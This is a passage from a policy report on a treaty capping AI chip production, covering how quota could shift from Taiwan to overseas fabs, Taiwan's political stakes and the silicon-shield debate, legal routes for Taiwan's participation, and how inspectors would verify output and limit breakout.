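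Some projects have no date. On its Arizona web page, TSMC describes the additional plants it announced in July only as an "intent". Wei told analysts that month that he had no firm schedule for them because timing would depend on the market. TrendForce reported that he took the same position in October 2025 on the second Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab, though both now have target dates. Negotiators should count a fab only when its owner has ordered equipment and named a customer.

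Under a tight cap, however, the early transfers would not need any new fabs. Twenty units would take about 4,600 wafers a month, less than half of what TSMC's first Arizona fab was processing in early 2025. The shortage is in packaging, and it should ease after Amkor's plant opens in 2028 and TSMC's by 2029. The two companies have signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

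If the treaty credited chips to the place that packaged them, the first few units could move out of Taiwan's quota without any change in fabrication. For example, if 5 of Taiwan's 90 units contained dies made in Arizona, packaging those units there too would lower Taiwan's quota to 85.

Even new overseas fabs would get the latest processes late. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. GeekRadar notes that TSMC plans to start A14 production in 2028 but has given no year for Arizona. Negotiators would therefore have to accept overseas chips one or two generations behind the latest.

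If a flat cap took effect in 2028, a realistic schedule would start slowly and still reach 70% in the fifth year.

| Year | Taiwan | Elsewhere | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 90 | 10 | Trial production at Amkor's Arizona plant |
| 2029 | 88 | 12 | Arizona dies packaged in Arizona; designs that Samsung or Intel can already make |
| 2030 | 84 | 16 | TSMC's Arizona packaging plant; 3-nanometre dies from Kumamoto |
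| 2031 | 78 | 22 | Second versions of major AI chips at Samsung or Intel; Arizona's third fab |
| 2032 | 70 | 30 | Larger volumes at the same sites |

This schedule plans for 90 units of production outside Taiwan over the five years, compared with 110 under even steps of four points a year, and it plans for less in every year before the last. But the extra 20 units would not be produced if packaging lines were not ready. The schedule should also include about two years of slack for each site, given how far TSMC's dates have moved.

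The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would add a political delay. Under Article VI, nobody could sell or transfer AI chip manufacturing equipment, even within one country, unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council would first assess the risk that the receiving state would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. China could therefore block machines bound for Arizona or Japan, and the United States could block machines bound for China. A site could not use its quota without its machines, so the council should approve the equipment when it reserves the quota.

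### Releasing quota when a site passes its tests

A company will not spend billions of dollars on a fab without some assurance that it will be allowed to use the fab. But if governments grant quota based only on a plan, the building may sit empty. They can solve both problems by reserving quota before the fab is built and releasing it only when the fab is ready. A company would receive a conditional right, for example to make 5 units a year for ten years, starting when its site passed the tests. It would lose the right and a deposit if the site was more than two years late.

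A site also needs to make some AI chips before anyone can test it, so the reserve should include trial quotas. A trial quota of one unit, or 50,000 chips, would keep about 230 wafers a month going through the fab, which is enough to measure yield on full-size AI dies.

The minimum yield a site must reach should depend on whether the cap counts wafers or finished chips. Under a wafer cap, the minimum should come from the break-even test. With the earlier illustrative values, the site would need at least 76% as many saleable dies per wafer as the established fab in Taiwan. Under a cap on finished chips, the site only has to show that it can fill its quota. In both cases, inspectors should average several months of production so that one good batch cannot decide the result.

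The packaging test should also count actual chips. Inspectors might require that at least 90% of the site's AI chips reach customers without any step in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona fab would have scored zero in July 2026. Opening a packaging plant would not be enough to pass, since its line might not handle AI chips.

Much of the evidence would already exist under the draft agreement, because inspectors would track chips through every stage and parties would give 14 days' notice before moving them. But Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Unless that definition included unpackaged dies, a company might be able to send them to Taiwan and back without notice.

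After the trial, the amount of quota could follow what the site had actually made:

next year's quota = the smaller of the site's reservation and 2 × this year's credited output

Credited output means chips that went through every production stage outside Taiwan. Two sites that each made 1 unit in the first year could together make up to 4 in the second, 8 in the third, 16 in the fourth and 32 in the fifth. That is fast enough for the 2028–2032 schedule, but a site whose output stayed at 2 units could never hold a quota of more than 4.

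Inspectors should be able to release quota without a new political decision. If the United States and China both had to approve each release, either could block it for reasons unrelated to yield. The World Trade Organization avoids a similar problem by adopting the rulings of its dispute panels unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. A chip treaty could likewise let inspectors release quota after a successful test unless the whole council voted against it.

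### Signs that the allocation is failing

Unused quota is the easiest sign of trouble to see. A new site will often fall short in its first year, but two bad years in a row suggest a deeper problem, such as a lack of customers. If the rule has cut Taiwan's quota to 70 chips and the other sites make only 22 of their 30, the world gets 92 chips instead of 100. Negotiators could withdraw quota that a site had left unused for two years and offer it to other sites outside Taiwan before lending any back to Taiwan.

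Companies may also send dies back to Taiwan for packaging after a site has passed its test. This will remain tempting because TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity there so quickly. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) reports that the city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases. Inspectors should therefore publish a quarterly figure for the share of each site's dies sent to Taiwan. If the treaty counted those chips against Taiwan's quota, a company would gain nothing by sending them.

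A company might also make just enough chips at a site to keep its quota while it concentrates on Taiwan. Fixed thresholds encourage this. From 2013, the European carbon market gave factories their full allocation of free permits only if they ran at half their historical output or more. Some cement companies raised production at weak plants to just above half, partly by moving it from their other plants. Making next year's quota proportional to this year's output would remove the threshold. Inspectors should also watch for outdated products, since a site still making 4-nanometre chips in 2035 might meet its output requirement while adding little useful computing power.

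Weak producers may come to treat their quota as permanent, as some European sugar companies did. Scarcity rent can keep a costly fab profitable for years, and by then workers and politicians will defend it. Such a fab should be judged against other sites outside Taiwan, not against Taiwan itself, because a site abroad can be worth having even if it never matches Taiwan's costs. If one fab makes a chip for 2.5 and another equally safe one could make it for 1.2, moving the quota saves 1.3 per chip with no loss of protection. Governments could encourage such moves by letting each quota expire after ten years and auctioning it again among sites outside Taiwan.

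## Securing Taiwan's agreement

All of these allocation rules depend on Taiwan's cooperation. Its government would have to limit how many AI chips TSMC makes on the island, and it decides whether TSMC may invest in the foreign fabs that would take over the quota. Under the 2028–2032 schedule, Taiwan would lose 20 of its 90 units. Taiwanese politicians have already refused larger transfers, partly because many believe the island's chip industry protects it from China.

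### What Taiwan has at stake

The chip industry accounts for roughly 20% of Taiwan's economic output, according to the Stimson Center. Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026) reports industry sales of about NT$4.3 trillion ($133 billion) in 2023 and a projected NT$8.4 trillion in 2026. TSMC alone had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, most of them in Taiwan. The Stimson Center counts over 300 companies on the island that design, make, package or test chips, and their closeness is one reason TSMC's fabs run so well.

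Moving AI quota would directly affect only a small part of this industry. Transferring 20 units out of 100 would shift 2% to 3% of the wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes, although TSMC's packaging plants would lose a larger share of their work. The cap itself might cost Taiwan more than the transfer. The illustrative cap of 5 million chips a year is probably below current output, so Taiwan would lose AI orders even under a share freeze, but higher prices could make up for some of the loss.

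Taiwan's government also uses tax credits to keep research at home. Under Article 10-2 of the *Industrial Innovation Statute* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), a company with a key place in the international supply chain can subtract from its corporate tax 25% of its spending on advanced research in Taiwan and 5% of its spending on equipment for advanced processes. Each credit can cover up to 30% of the year's tax.

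Taiwan's bargaining power is the hardest loss to compensate. Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and its government uses chips to win support from other countries. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that President Lai Ching-te promoted Taiwan as a reliable democratic supplier at a trade show in September, where a European Commission official was seeking Taiwanese investment. A payment could replace lost sales but would not give foreign governments a reason to send officials to Taipei.

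### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison introduced the idea of a silicon shield in a newspaper article in 2000 and a book the following year. Taiwan was already a major supplier of chips and computer parts, which Addison compared to oil. The United States had gone to war in 1991 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, partly to protect oil supplies, and Addison expected it to protect its source of electronics too. He thought China would hold back from attacking Taiwan because it foresaw this response and because its own economy needed Taiwanese technology.

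The argument is that dependence on Taiwan's chips both deters China and brings other countries to the island's defence. The lack of an invasion since Addison wrote is weak evidence for either claim, because China also didn't invade in the preceding fifty years.

Political scientists disagree about whether trade prevents wars. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that close economic ties made military disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. A year later, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded more with each other had fewer disputes between 1950 and 1985. Dale Copeland suggests a way to reconcile such results in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), arguing that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. Japan, for example, depended on American oil in 1941 and went to war after the United States cut off the supply.

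If Copeland is right, AI chips do little to deter China, because it is losing access to the ones made in Taiwan. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders it used to accept from Chinese designers and now generally limits those customers to older processes. A halt in Taiwanese production would therefore deprive China of few AI chips. China still buys many other Taiwanese chips for its electronics factories, and these probably deter it more.

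China's leaders may also accept any economic loss to achieve unification. As precedents, Asia Times cites how Beijing risked Hong Kong's profitability to assert control there and accepted sanctions after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. In an interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, former TSMC vice-president Chen Chien-pang quotes former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd's view that chips will neither prompt China to attack Taiwan nor deter it from attacking. Chen advises Taiwanese people not to use the term "silicon shield", because TSMC's executives have never wanted the company on the front line of a chip war.

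Some Chinese commentators have described the fabs as a prize. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-linked think tank in Beijing, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Captured fabs would probably be of little use without foreign machines, parts and chemicals, as TSMC's chairman at the time pointed out. But China could gain an advantage by denying the fabs to the United States.

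The claim that chips bring allies is also doubtful. The United States sent warships to protect Taiwan in 1950 and again in 1996, before the island's fabs led the world. Taipei Times' *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025) uses this history to argue that American support depends on Taiwan's location and would continue without the chip industry. The 2025 US National Security Strategy cites chips as one reason for American interest in Taiwan but gives more weight to the island's position between Northeast and Southeast Asia.

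American arguments over whether to defend Taiwan are often based on considerations other than chips. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, considers Taiwan important to the United States but not enough to justify war with China. An essay published by CIMSEC, a centre for maritime security, argues that abandoning Taiwan would damage American power more than defending it would. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) goes beyond doubting the shield and warns that it could become a trap for the United States.

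Addison's comparison with oil is weakest once a war has begun. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and crews had put out the fires by that November, but destroyed fabs could take many years to replace. Allies who fought for Taiwan would therefore probably not save their chip supply, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent a war than to join one. The evidence fits the Stimson Center's more modest claim better than Addison's: the shield raises the risks of attacking Taiwan without making the island invincible.

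### Would spreading production make Taiwan safer?

In September 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used Taiwan's dominance as an argument for moving production. If Taiwan made 95% of the chips, he asked in a television interview, how would the United States get the ones it needed to protect the island? With half of production at home, "we have the capacity to do what we need to do" (Liu, in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*). Lutnick also said that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless a significant share of production moved, according to Chung, in *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?*

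Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), replied that dividing TSMC's most advanced capacity would weaken the silicon shield and deprive Taiwan of its strategic leverage. Sacks, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a wider fear in Taiwan that the United States will hollow out the island's chip industry and then abandon it. Others think this gives chips too much importance. A commentary in the Taipei Times objected to an American columnist's claim that moving chip production away from Taiwan was "slightly ominous" for the island's security, arguing that the strength of the silicon shield was too narrow a test of that security.

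Lutnick's argument is about America's ability to fight, while his critics are concerned with its willingness, so both could be right. His argument probably weakens as more production moves. The American military needs far fewer chips than civilian companies do, so the first units moved would add the most to America's ability to fight and do the least to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. After a transfer of 20 units, Taiwan would still make 70% of the world's AI chips and most of the advanced chips for phones and computers. A transfer of 50 units would be much harder to justify with Lutnick's argument.

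American willingness to fight also depends on how much leaders believe the country needs Taiwan. President Trump has said that the United States will have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term, which experts consider impossible, as Focus Taiwan reported in July. A president who believed this might think the country could do without Taiwan long before it could. Negotiators could reduce this danger by regularly publishing figures on how much of the chip supply still depended on Taiwan.

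### What Taiwan has refused and accepted

Taiwan's government has refused to divide chip production with the United States, but it has let TSMC expand there.

| Date | Proposal | Taiwan's response |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | A 50-50 split of chip production | Refused |
| January 2026 | At least $250 billion of Taiwanese investment in the United States, with lower tariffs | Accepted |
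| January–February 2026 | 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States | "Impossible" |
| July 2026 | Another $100 billion from TSMC for Arizona | Accepted |

The percentages Taiwan refused were never clearly defined. Liu describes the 50-50 proposal as half of Taiwan's production capacity, while Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) describes it as enough American production to meet half of American demand. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says 70% of the company's revenue comes from the United States (NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*). If American customers bought 70 of every 100 chips, half of their demand would be 35 chips, while half of production would be 50. A 40% share could mean 28 chips or 40. A treaty would have to define its percentages more precisely.

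Deputy Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, refused the 40% target, telling the Americans that Taiwan's share of advanced chips came from an ecosystem that took decades to develop and that "we can't distribute production capacity", according to Focus Taiwan. The same objection would also apply to a quota treaty, which by definition distributes production capacity. The cabinet was more comfortable with TSMC's extra $100 billion, which it described as a response to market demand. Its spokesperson stressed that TSMC also planned 13 more plants in Taiwan, so most of its capacity and its newest technology would stay there (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)).

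This attitude is a reason to give other places only the growth in the cap. If the cap is flat, the treaty would need to offer Taiwan something else.

In January, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said a realistic American share of chips made on 5-nanometre and newer processes would be 20% by 2036, heise online's *Chip Manufacturing* reports. The 2028–2032 schedule would have 30% of AI chips made outside Taiwan by 2032. Taiwan would probably consider that fast, even though the 30% includes chips made in Japan, South Korea and China, and the American share could stay below 20%.

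### The rule on keeping new processes at home

Taiwan can also slow the transfer by controlling its companies' investment abroad. Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which the legislature amended in 2025, requires companies to get approval before they invest in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry sets these criteria in separate regulations.

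The ministry may refuse an investment, approve only part of it or add conditions. It can do this if the investment affects national security, harms economic development, affects compliance with international agreements or comes from a company with an unresolved major labour dispute. If one of these problems arises after approval, the ministry can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment. The amendment let the cabinet decide when Article 22 would take effect.

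The fines for investing without approval are tiny for a company of TSMC's size. The highest is NT$10 million (about $300,000), for a repeated violation, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan's power to refuse an investment or order a withdrawal matters much more. By September 2026, its economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments since 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $265 billion the company plans to spend in Arizona. If Taiwan disliked a treaty, it could hold up the fabs and packaging plants meant to receive the quota.

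Article 22 doesn't contain the technology limit it is best known for. Under this limit, which officials call "N minus 1", TSMC may make chips abroad only if they are at least one generation older than the newest in production in Taiwan. A minister confirmed in March 2025 that the limit applied to TSMC's American investment (TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025)), and the premier linked it to the amended law, according to heise online's *Now official*. More recent accounts describe a stricter limit, "N minus 2". Particle.news' *Taiwan Reaffirms N-2 Export Limits, Keeping TSMC's Cutting Edge at Home* attributes it to a deputy science minister and adds that the economy ministry would review large projects case by case.

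The effect of N minus 2 depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from the second half of 2027, when its A16 process should be in production in Taiwan. If A16 is a new generation after 2 nanometres, the 3-nanometre process will be two generations behind and allowed. If A16 is only a version of the 2-nanometre process, 3-nanometre production in Arizona might have to wait until A14 enters production in 2028.

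A treaty could avoid this dispute by setting the delay in years. In 2024 the head of Taiwan's science council expected 2-nanometre production to start in the United States in about 2028, three years later than in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024)). A three-year delay would do the world little harm, since many AI chips use processes at least that old. The treaty would also need to cover packaging, which is absent from the published descriptions of the limit.

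### Government, opposition and public opinion

No large party in Taiwan supports splitting chip production 50-50 with the United States. Then-KMT chairman Eric Chu called Lutnick's proposal "exploitation and plunder", and Huang Kuo-chang of the smaller Taiwan People's Party said it would hollow out Taiwan's technology sector (CNBC's *Taiwan rejects U.S. proposal for '50-50' chip production*). Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) also refused it, though it is more willing to rely on agreements with Washington. When a new American trade inquiry raised the prospect of more tariffs in November 2026, the two opposition parties urged caution, while the DPP trusted the 15% rate in the agreements Taiwan had signed (應 (2026), in *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告*).

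The governing party has no majority in the legislature, so it would need opposition votes to approve a treaty or pass a law implementing one. Taiwan holds presidential and legislative elections in January 2028, just as the illustrative schedule begins. Negotiators would need support from the KMT as well, or the next government might refuse to continue.

Business leaders seem more flexible. At the September trade show, Foxconn's chairman said companies had to think about making products "with Taiwan, not in Taiwan", and the chief operating officer of ASE, the largest chip packaging company, agreed they had no choice. Wendell Huang told NPR that one reason for TSMC to expand abroad is that Taiwan is a small island with limited resources. Glenn Tiffert of Stanford University's Hoover Institution thinks Taiwan itself relies too much on chips and should leave resources for other industries (Taipei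 Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026)).

There seems to be no poll on AI chip quotas, but surveys suggest that Taiwan's public would doubt American promises. In March 2025, 59.6% of respondents did not consider the United States trustworthy, almost 10 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States*. More than 40% thought it probably or definitely would not intervene in a war over Taiwan. The Stimson Center warns that American talk of taking the chip industry back strengthens pro-Beijing arguments in Taiwan. A quota treaty that looked like another American demand could have the same effect.

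### Terms that Taiwan might accept

A guaranteed minimum quota would address Taiwan's fear that a first cut would lead to many more. The guarantee could be a number of chips or a share of the cap. Suppose the cap were 100 units and the treaty guaranteed Taiwan at least 70. If the cap fell to 77, Taiwan would have 91% of the total, and diversification would have failed. If the cap rose to 128, the guarantee would cover only 55% of it. A guaranteed share, perhaps 60%, would avoid both problems. Taiwan would still lose output whenever the cap fell, but so would the other producers.

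Taiwan could also receive part of the scarcity rent. In the earlier example, each chip earns a rent of 2 in Taiwan and 1.8 elsewhere. Moving 20 units would reduce the rent earned in Taiwan by 40 a year and increase the rent earned elsewhere by 36. Even if the new sites gave Taiwan all their gain, Taiwan would still lose 4 a year, because production costs more abroad. Governments would have to pay the rest from auction revenue or taxes.

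Full compensation might not be necessary if TSMC owned the new fabs, because the company would then lose only 4. Taiwan's government, which taxes corporate profits at 20%, could lose up to 8 in revenue because the country hosting the new fabs would probably tax their profits first. A payment of about 12 a year could cover both losses. That is about 6% of the total rent and a small price for Taiwan's agreement, but it would not compensate workers and suppliers for orders that went abroad.

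Letting Taiwanese companies own the fabs abroad is therefore a valuable concession in itself. The treaty could reserve at least half of the quota that leaves Taiwan for Taiwanese-owned fabs, which would fit current plans because TSMC runs the leading candidate sites. However, this would provide less protection against problems that affect all of TSMC's fabs, and leave less quota to attract designers to Samsung or Intel. It also wouldn't satisfy people who value the silicon shield, since the shield depends on where the fabs are.

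Keeping research in Taiwan would preserve more of the island's influence. Chen Chien-pang compares TSMC's foreign fabs to branch temples, which carry the spirit of a bodhisattva but must return to the main temple to renew their power. This dependence benefits Taiwan but weakens the protection that foreign fabs offer. The treaty could let TSMC keep developing new processes in Hsinchu, provided its foreign sites passed the one-year test of running existing processes without Taiwanese help.

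Taiwan would probably value a security commitment most, but the United States would find it the hardest offer to make credible. Lutnick suggested exchanging half of the supply chain for "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for American arms sales to Taiwan but does not oblige the United States to fight. A new defence treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and China would be very unlikely to join a chip agreement that contained one. American policy may also change soon. Brookings and the RAND Corporation asked five authors to examine it, and all five proposed changes, while some participants in the accompanying workshops wanted the United States to retrench (Brookings (2026)).

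Recent trade policy gives Taiwan another reason for caution, because it shows that the legal basis of an American promise can disappear. After the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Taiwan had been negotiating over, the Trump administration opened an inquiry into excess production capacity in 16 major trading partners as a basis for new tariffs (應 (2026), in *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅*). Taiwan's government is nonetheless confident that the terms it negotiated will hold.

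Protection provided before the quota moves would be more credible than a promise. In the CSIS war games, Taiwan ran out of natural gas about 10 days into a blockade. If the United States and Japan paid for larger gas stores and spare parts for the electricity grid before 2029, Taiwan would keep them whatever a later American president decided. The extra fuel would also help the fabs survive a short blockade. China might object, but fuel storage is less provocative than a defence treaty.

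Slower cuts would give Taiwan time to see whether the others kept their word. The illustrative schedule moves only 2 units in its first year and 4 in the next. Each further cut could depend on delivery of specific items, such as a completed gas terminal or a compensation payment. These conditions would give Taiwan some opportunity to delay, so they should be few and easy to check. A vague condition such as "adequate security" would let either side stop the process whenever it liked.

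A guaranteed share and early help with energy seem the most useful of these terms, because they address Taiwan's fear of giving up its leverage and getting nothing lasting in return. Money is easier to arrange but addresses a less serious concern. No combination of them would persuade a government that believed any loss of AI quota made an invasion more likely.

### An agreement without a signature

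China treats Taiwan as one of its provinces and objects when Taiwan joins treaties as a state. The United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, and the United States ended formal relations with Taipei in 1979. Taiwan therefore could not sign a chip treaty as a state if China was also a party. Beijing might offer to accept the treaty on Taiwan's behalf, but Taipei would refuse because agreeing would concede China's claim to rule the island.

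Even a limited agreement with a friendly country can stall. In October, Lai was still calling for progress on an unsigned trade cooperation framework with Canada (Focus Taiwan's *Lai calls for progress on unsigned Taiwan-Canada trade framework* (2026)). Several existing arrangements nevertheless show how Taiwan can take on international obligations.

| Arrangement | How Taiwan takes part |
|---|---|
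| World Trade Organization | As a "separate customs territory", alongside China |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Tuna fisheries | As a "fishing entity" called Chinese Taipei |
| Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains | A joint statement of support with the United States |

Tuna regulation is the closest precedent because it also uses quotas. The commission for the western and central Pacific, to which China also belongs, lets Taiwan take part in decisions as a "fishing entity" that has agreed in writing to follow the rules. The Atlantic commission gives Taiwan a catch quota without making it a full member. In 2005 it cut Taiwan's quota for bigeye tuna by about 70% after finding serious violations, and Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred fishing vessels. Taiwan can evidently hold a quota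 and comply with a large cut without being recognized as a state. But a chip commission would have less power over Taiwan, because no other place could quickly replace its fabs.

A chip treaty could copy this approach and admit "chip-producing territories" by written declaration. Taiwan would promise to keep within its quota, and the treaty would guarantee it a minimum share and a vote on changes to its own allocation. If China refused to let Taiwan vote, the United States could promise to veto any deeper cut in the Executive Council that Taiwan opposed. Taiwan would then have to trust the United States on the issue on which the two governments have disagreed.

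The obligation could also come from Taiwan's own law. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the economy ministry is already planning to align Taiwan's export rules with American controls under the bilateral trade agreement. A quota would need a new law, because Article 22 covers investment abroad and gives the ministry no power to limit production at home. The law could require a licence for each year's AI chip output and take effect only when the other parties had ratified the treaty. A future legislature could repeal the law, so the minimum share and payments should end if it did.

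If companies held the quotas, TSMC could also sign a contract with the treaty's authority, agreeing to open its fabs to inspectors and accept penalties for exceeding its quota. This would avoid the question of Taiwan's statehood, but the contract could not bind Taiwan's government, which might order TSMC to break it in an emergency. The contract would therefore work best alongside a national law.

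Inspections would be the most sensitive part of any of these arrangements. Taiwan is unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's fabs, where they could learn about its technology and its weak points. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial solution, since they let governments reject individual inspectors. A chip treaty could use inspectors from countries that both sides accept, and could give China production totals but not details of how each fab works.

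## Keeping the cap enforceable as fabs, standby capacity and stockpiles grow

A production cap is easiest to check when a few plants make all the AI chips. Moving quota out of Taiwan adds plants and gives more governments the means to break out of the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls today's concentrated supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, because tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls on AI hardware will work only while production stays concentrated. This advice conflicts with the goal of protecting the chip supply from an attack on Taiwan.

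### What inspectors would check at each site

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring at every production stage but leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives a detailed list of checks for fabs, based on nuclear inspections. The table extends this list to the other stages.

| Site | What inspectors would check | Cheating this could reveal |
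|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | Machines sold and delivered | Secret fabs or packaging lines |
| Fab | Building layout, machines, purchases of materials, goods leaving | Undeclared wafers or AI dies recorded as phone chips |
| Memory plant | High-bandwidth memory made and who bought it | Memory for undeclared AI chips |
| Packaging plant | Dies and memory arriving, finished chips leaving | Output above quota |
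| Server assembly plant | Serial numbers and destinations | Chips diverted to secret data centres |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. If one extreme ultraviolet machine can expose 100,000 wafers a month and each AI wafer has to pass through it 14 times, the machine could support about 7,000 AI wafers a month. At 18 chips per wafer, that is enough for about 1.5 million AI chips a year, so four such machines could supply the illustrative cap of 5 million chips. A count of the machines would therefore reveal an undeclared fab, but it would not show whether a declared one was making AI chips or phone chips.

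Packaging is a better stage at which to count AI chips. They are easy to recognise there because they carry so much memory, and inspectors can compare records from different companies. Nvidia's B200, for example, has eight memory stacks, so 1 million chips need 8 million stacks. If memory companies had sold 9 million stacks to a plant that reported making 1 million B200s, inspectors would look for the other million stacks.

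If the cap counted computing power, inspectors would also need to know how fast each chip was. Independent engineers could take sample chips apart to estimate this, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes gathering evidence from staff through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which work because large groups struggle to keep secrets.

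Arms inspectors did similar work under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving each other's former missile plants. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. At 18 chips per wafer, the dies for 50,000 AI chips would fit in about 110 standard boxes of 25 wafers, so inspectors at a fab would have to check boxes as well as trucks. Smugglers also target finished servers. US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review*.

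Researchers disagree about how soon fab inspections could begin. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors, cameras and staff interviews could be in place in under a year. Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections as only moderately ready, meaning they would still take significant effort to put into practice. The more cautious rating seems safer for a production cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include a cap. Neither of those two specifies fab inspections, although both would track chips.

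### How the work grows with the number of sites

Some of the work barely grows as production spreads. To check that chips are where the records place them, inspectors can examine a random sample. Baker gives a formula for the number they need:

chips to examine = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired chance of catching a violation, M is the number of missing chips and N is the total. If 50,000 of 5 million chips were missing, inspectors would need to examine about 230 for a 90% chance of noticing. Now suppose ten sites each made 500,000 chips and all the missing ones came from a single site. Examining 22 chips at each site would give the same 90% chance, for a total of 220.

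But sampling can't find chips that nobody recorded. To find those, inspectors have to watch each site continuously, so the number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of sites. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people. With four posts at each site, 10 sites would need 200 inspectors and 25 would need 500. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the extra 15 sites would add $90 million a year, the price of 3,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. The staffing and pay figures are invented, but the cost would be small under any similar assumptions.

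The workload of inspecting chip plants seems manageable when compared with nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, by Baker's figures, and checks the full inventory of most of the 700 facilities it covers. A large facility can take up to 10 inspectors one to two weeks. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, and adding packaging and memory plants would still leave the total far below 700.

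Many of these sites would need inspectors under a share freeze too. The draft agreement covers plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do, so it would include Intel's and Samsung's advanced fabs even if they had no quota. Memory makers are also expanding regardless of any treaty. Semiconductor Engineering reports that SK Hynix is building a $12.9 billion packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in South Korea and plans to open a new fab there in February 2027. Moving quota would mainly add AI packaging lines and change what existing fabs make.

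Access is likely to be a bigger problem than staffing. Each new host government would have to admit foreign inspectors before its plants could make AI chips. A few clusters would be easier to manage than many scattered sites. One team in Phoenix could cover the TSMC, Intel and Amkor plants, although they share a risk of drought or power failure.

Inspectors must also look beyond the declared sites. Baker recounts that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A hidden packaging line seems more plausible, since it would be smaller and could use dies that a declared fab had recorded as another product. Tracking packaging machines from the factory that made them would make such a line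 harder to hide.

### How dispersal changes the risk of breakout

Capacity that could replace Taiwan's chips after an attack could also supply a government that left the agreement. That government's output would depend on the production stage where it had the least capacity. At 10,000 wafers a month, TSMC's first Arizona fab could make dies for about 2.2 million AI chips a year, but without packaging in the United States, few of those dies would become finished chips. When the Arizona packaging plants open, their capacity will largely determine how fast the United States could build up its stock of AI chips.

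The effect of such a build-up depends on how many chips a country already has. Most AI chips are in American data centres, according to Barnett. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data showing that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Another 2.2 million chips a year would increase the American stock by at most about a fifth in the first year but would double China's in about six months. New capacity in Arizona therefore changes the United States' position less than the same capacity would change China's, though only because the United States is so far ahead.

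Having more host countries also makes it more likely that one of them will leave. If each had a 2% chance of leaving in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one left would be 4% with two hosts and 11% with six. The illustrative 2028–2032 schedule would add few countries, because its main recipients are the United States, South Korea and Japan, and the first two already have leading-edge fabs.

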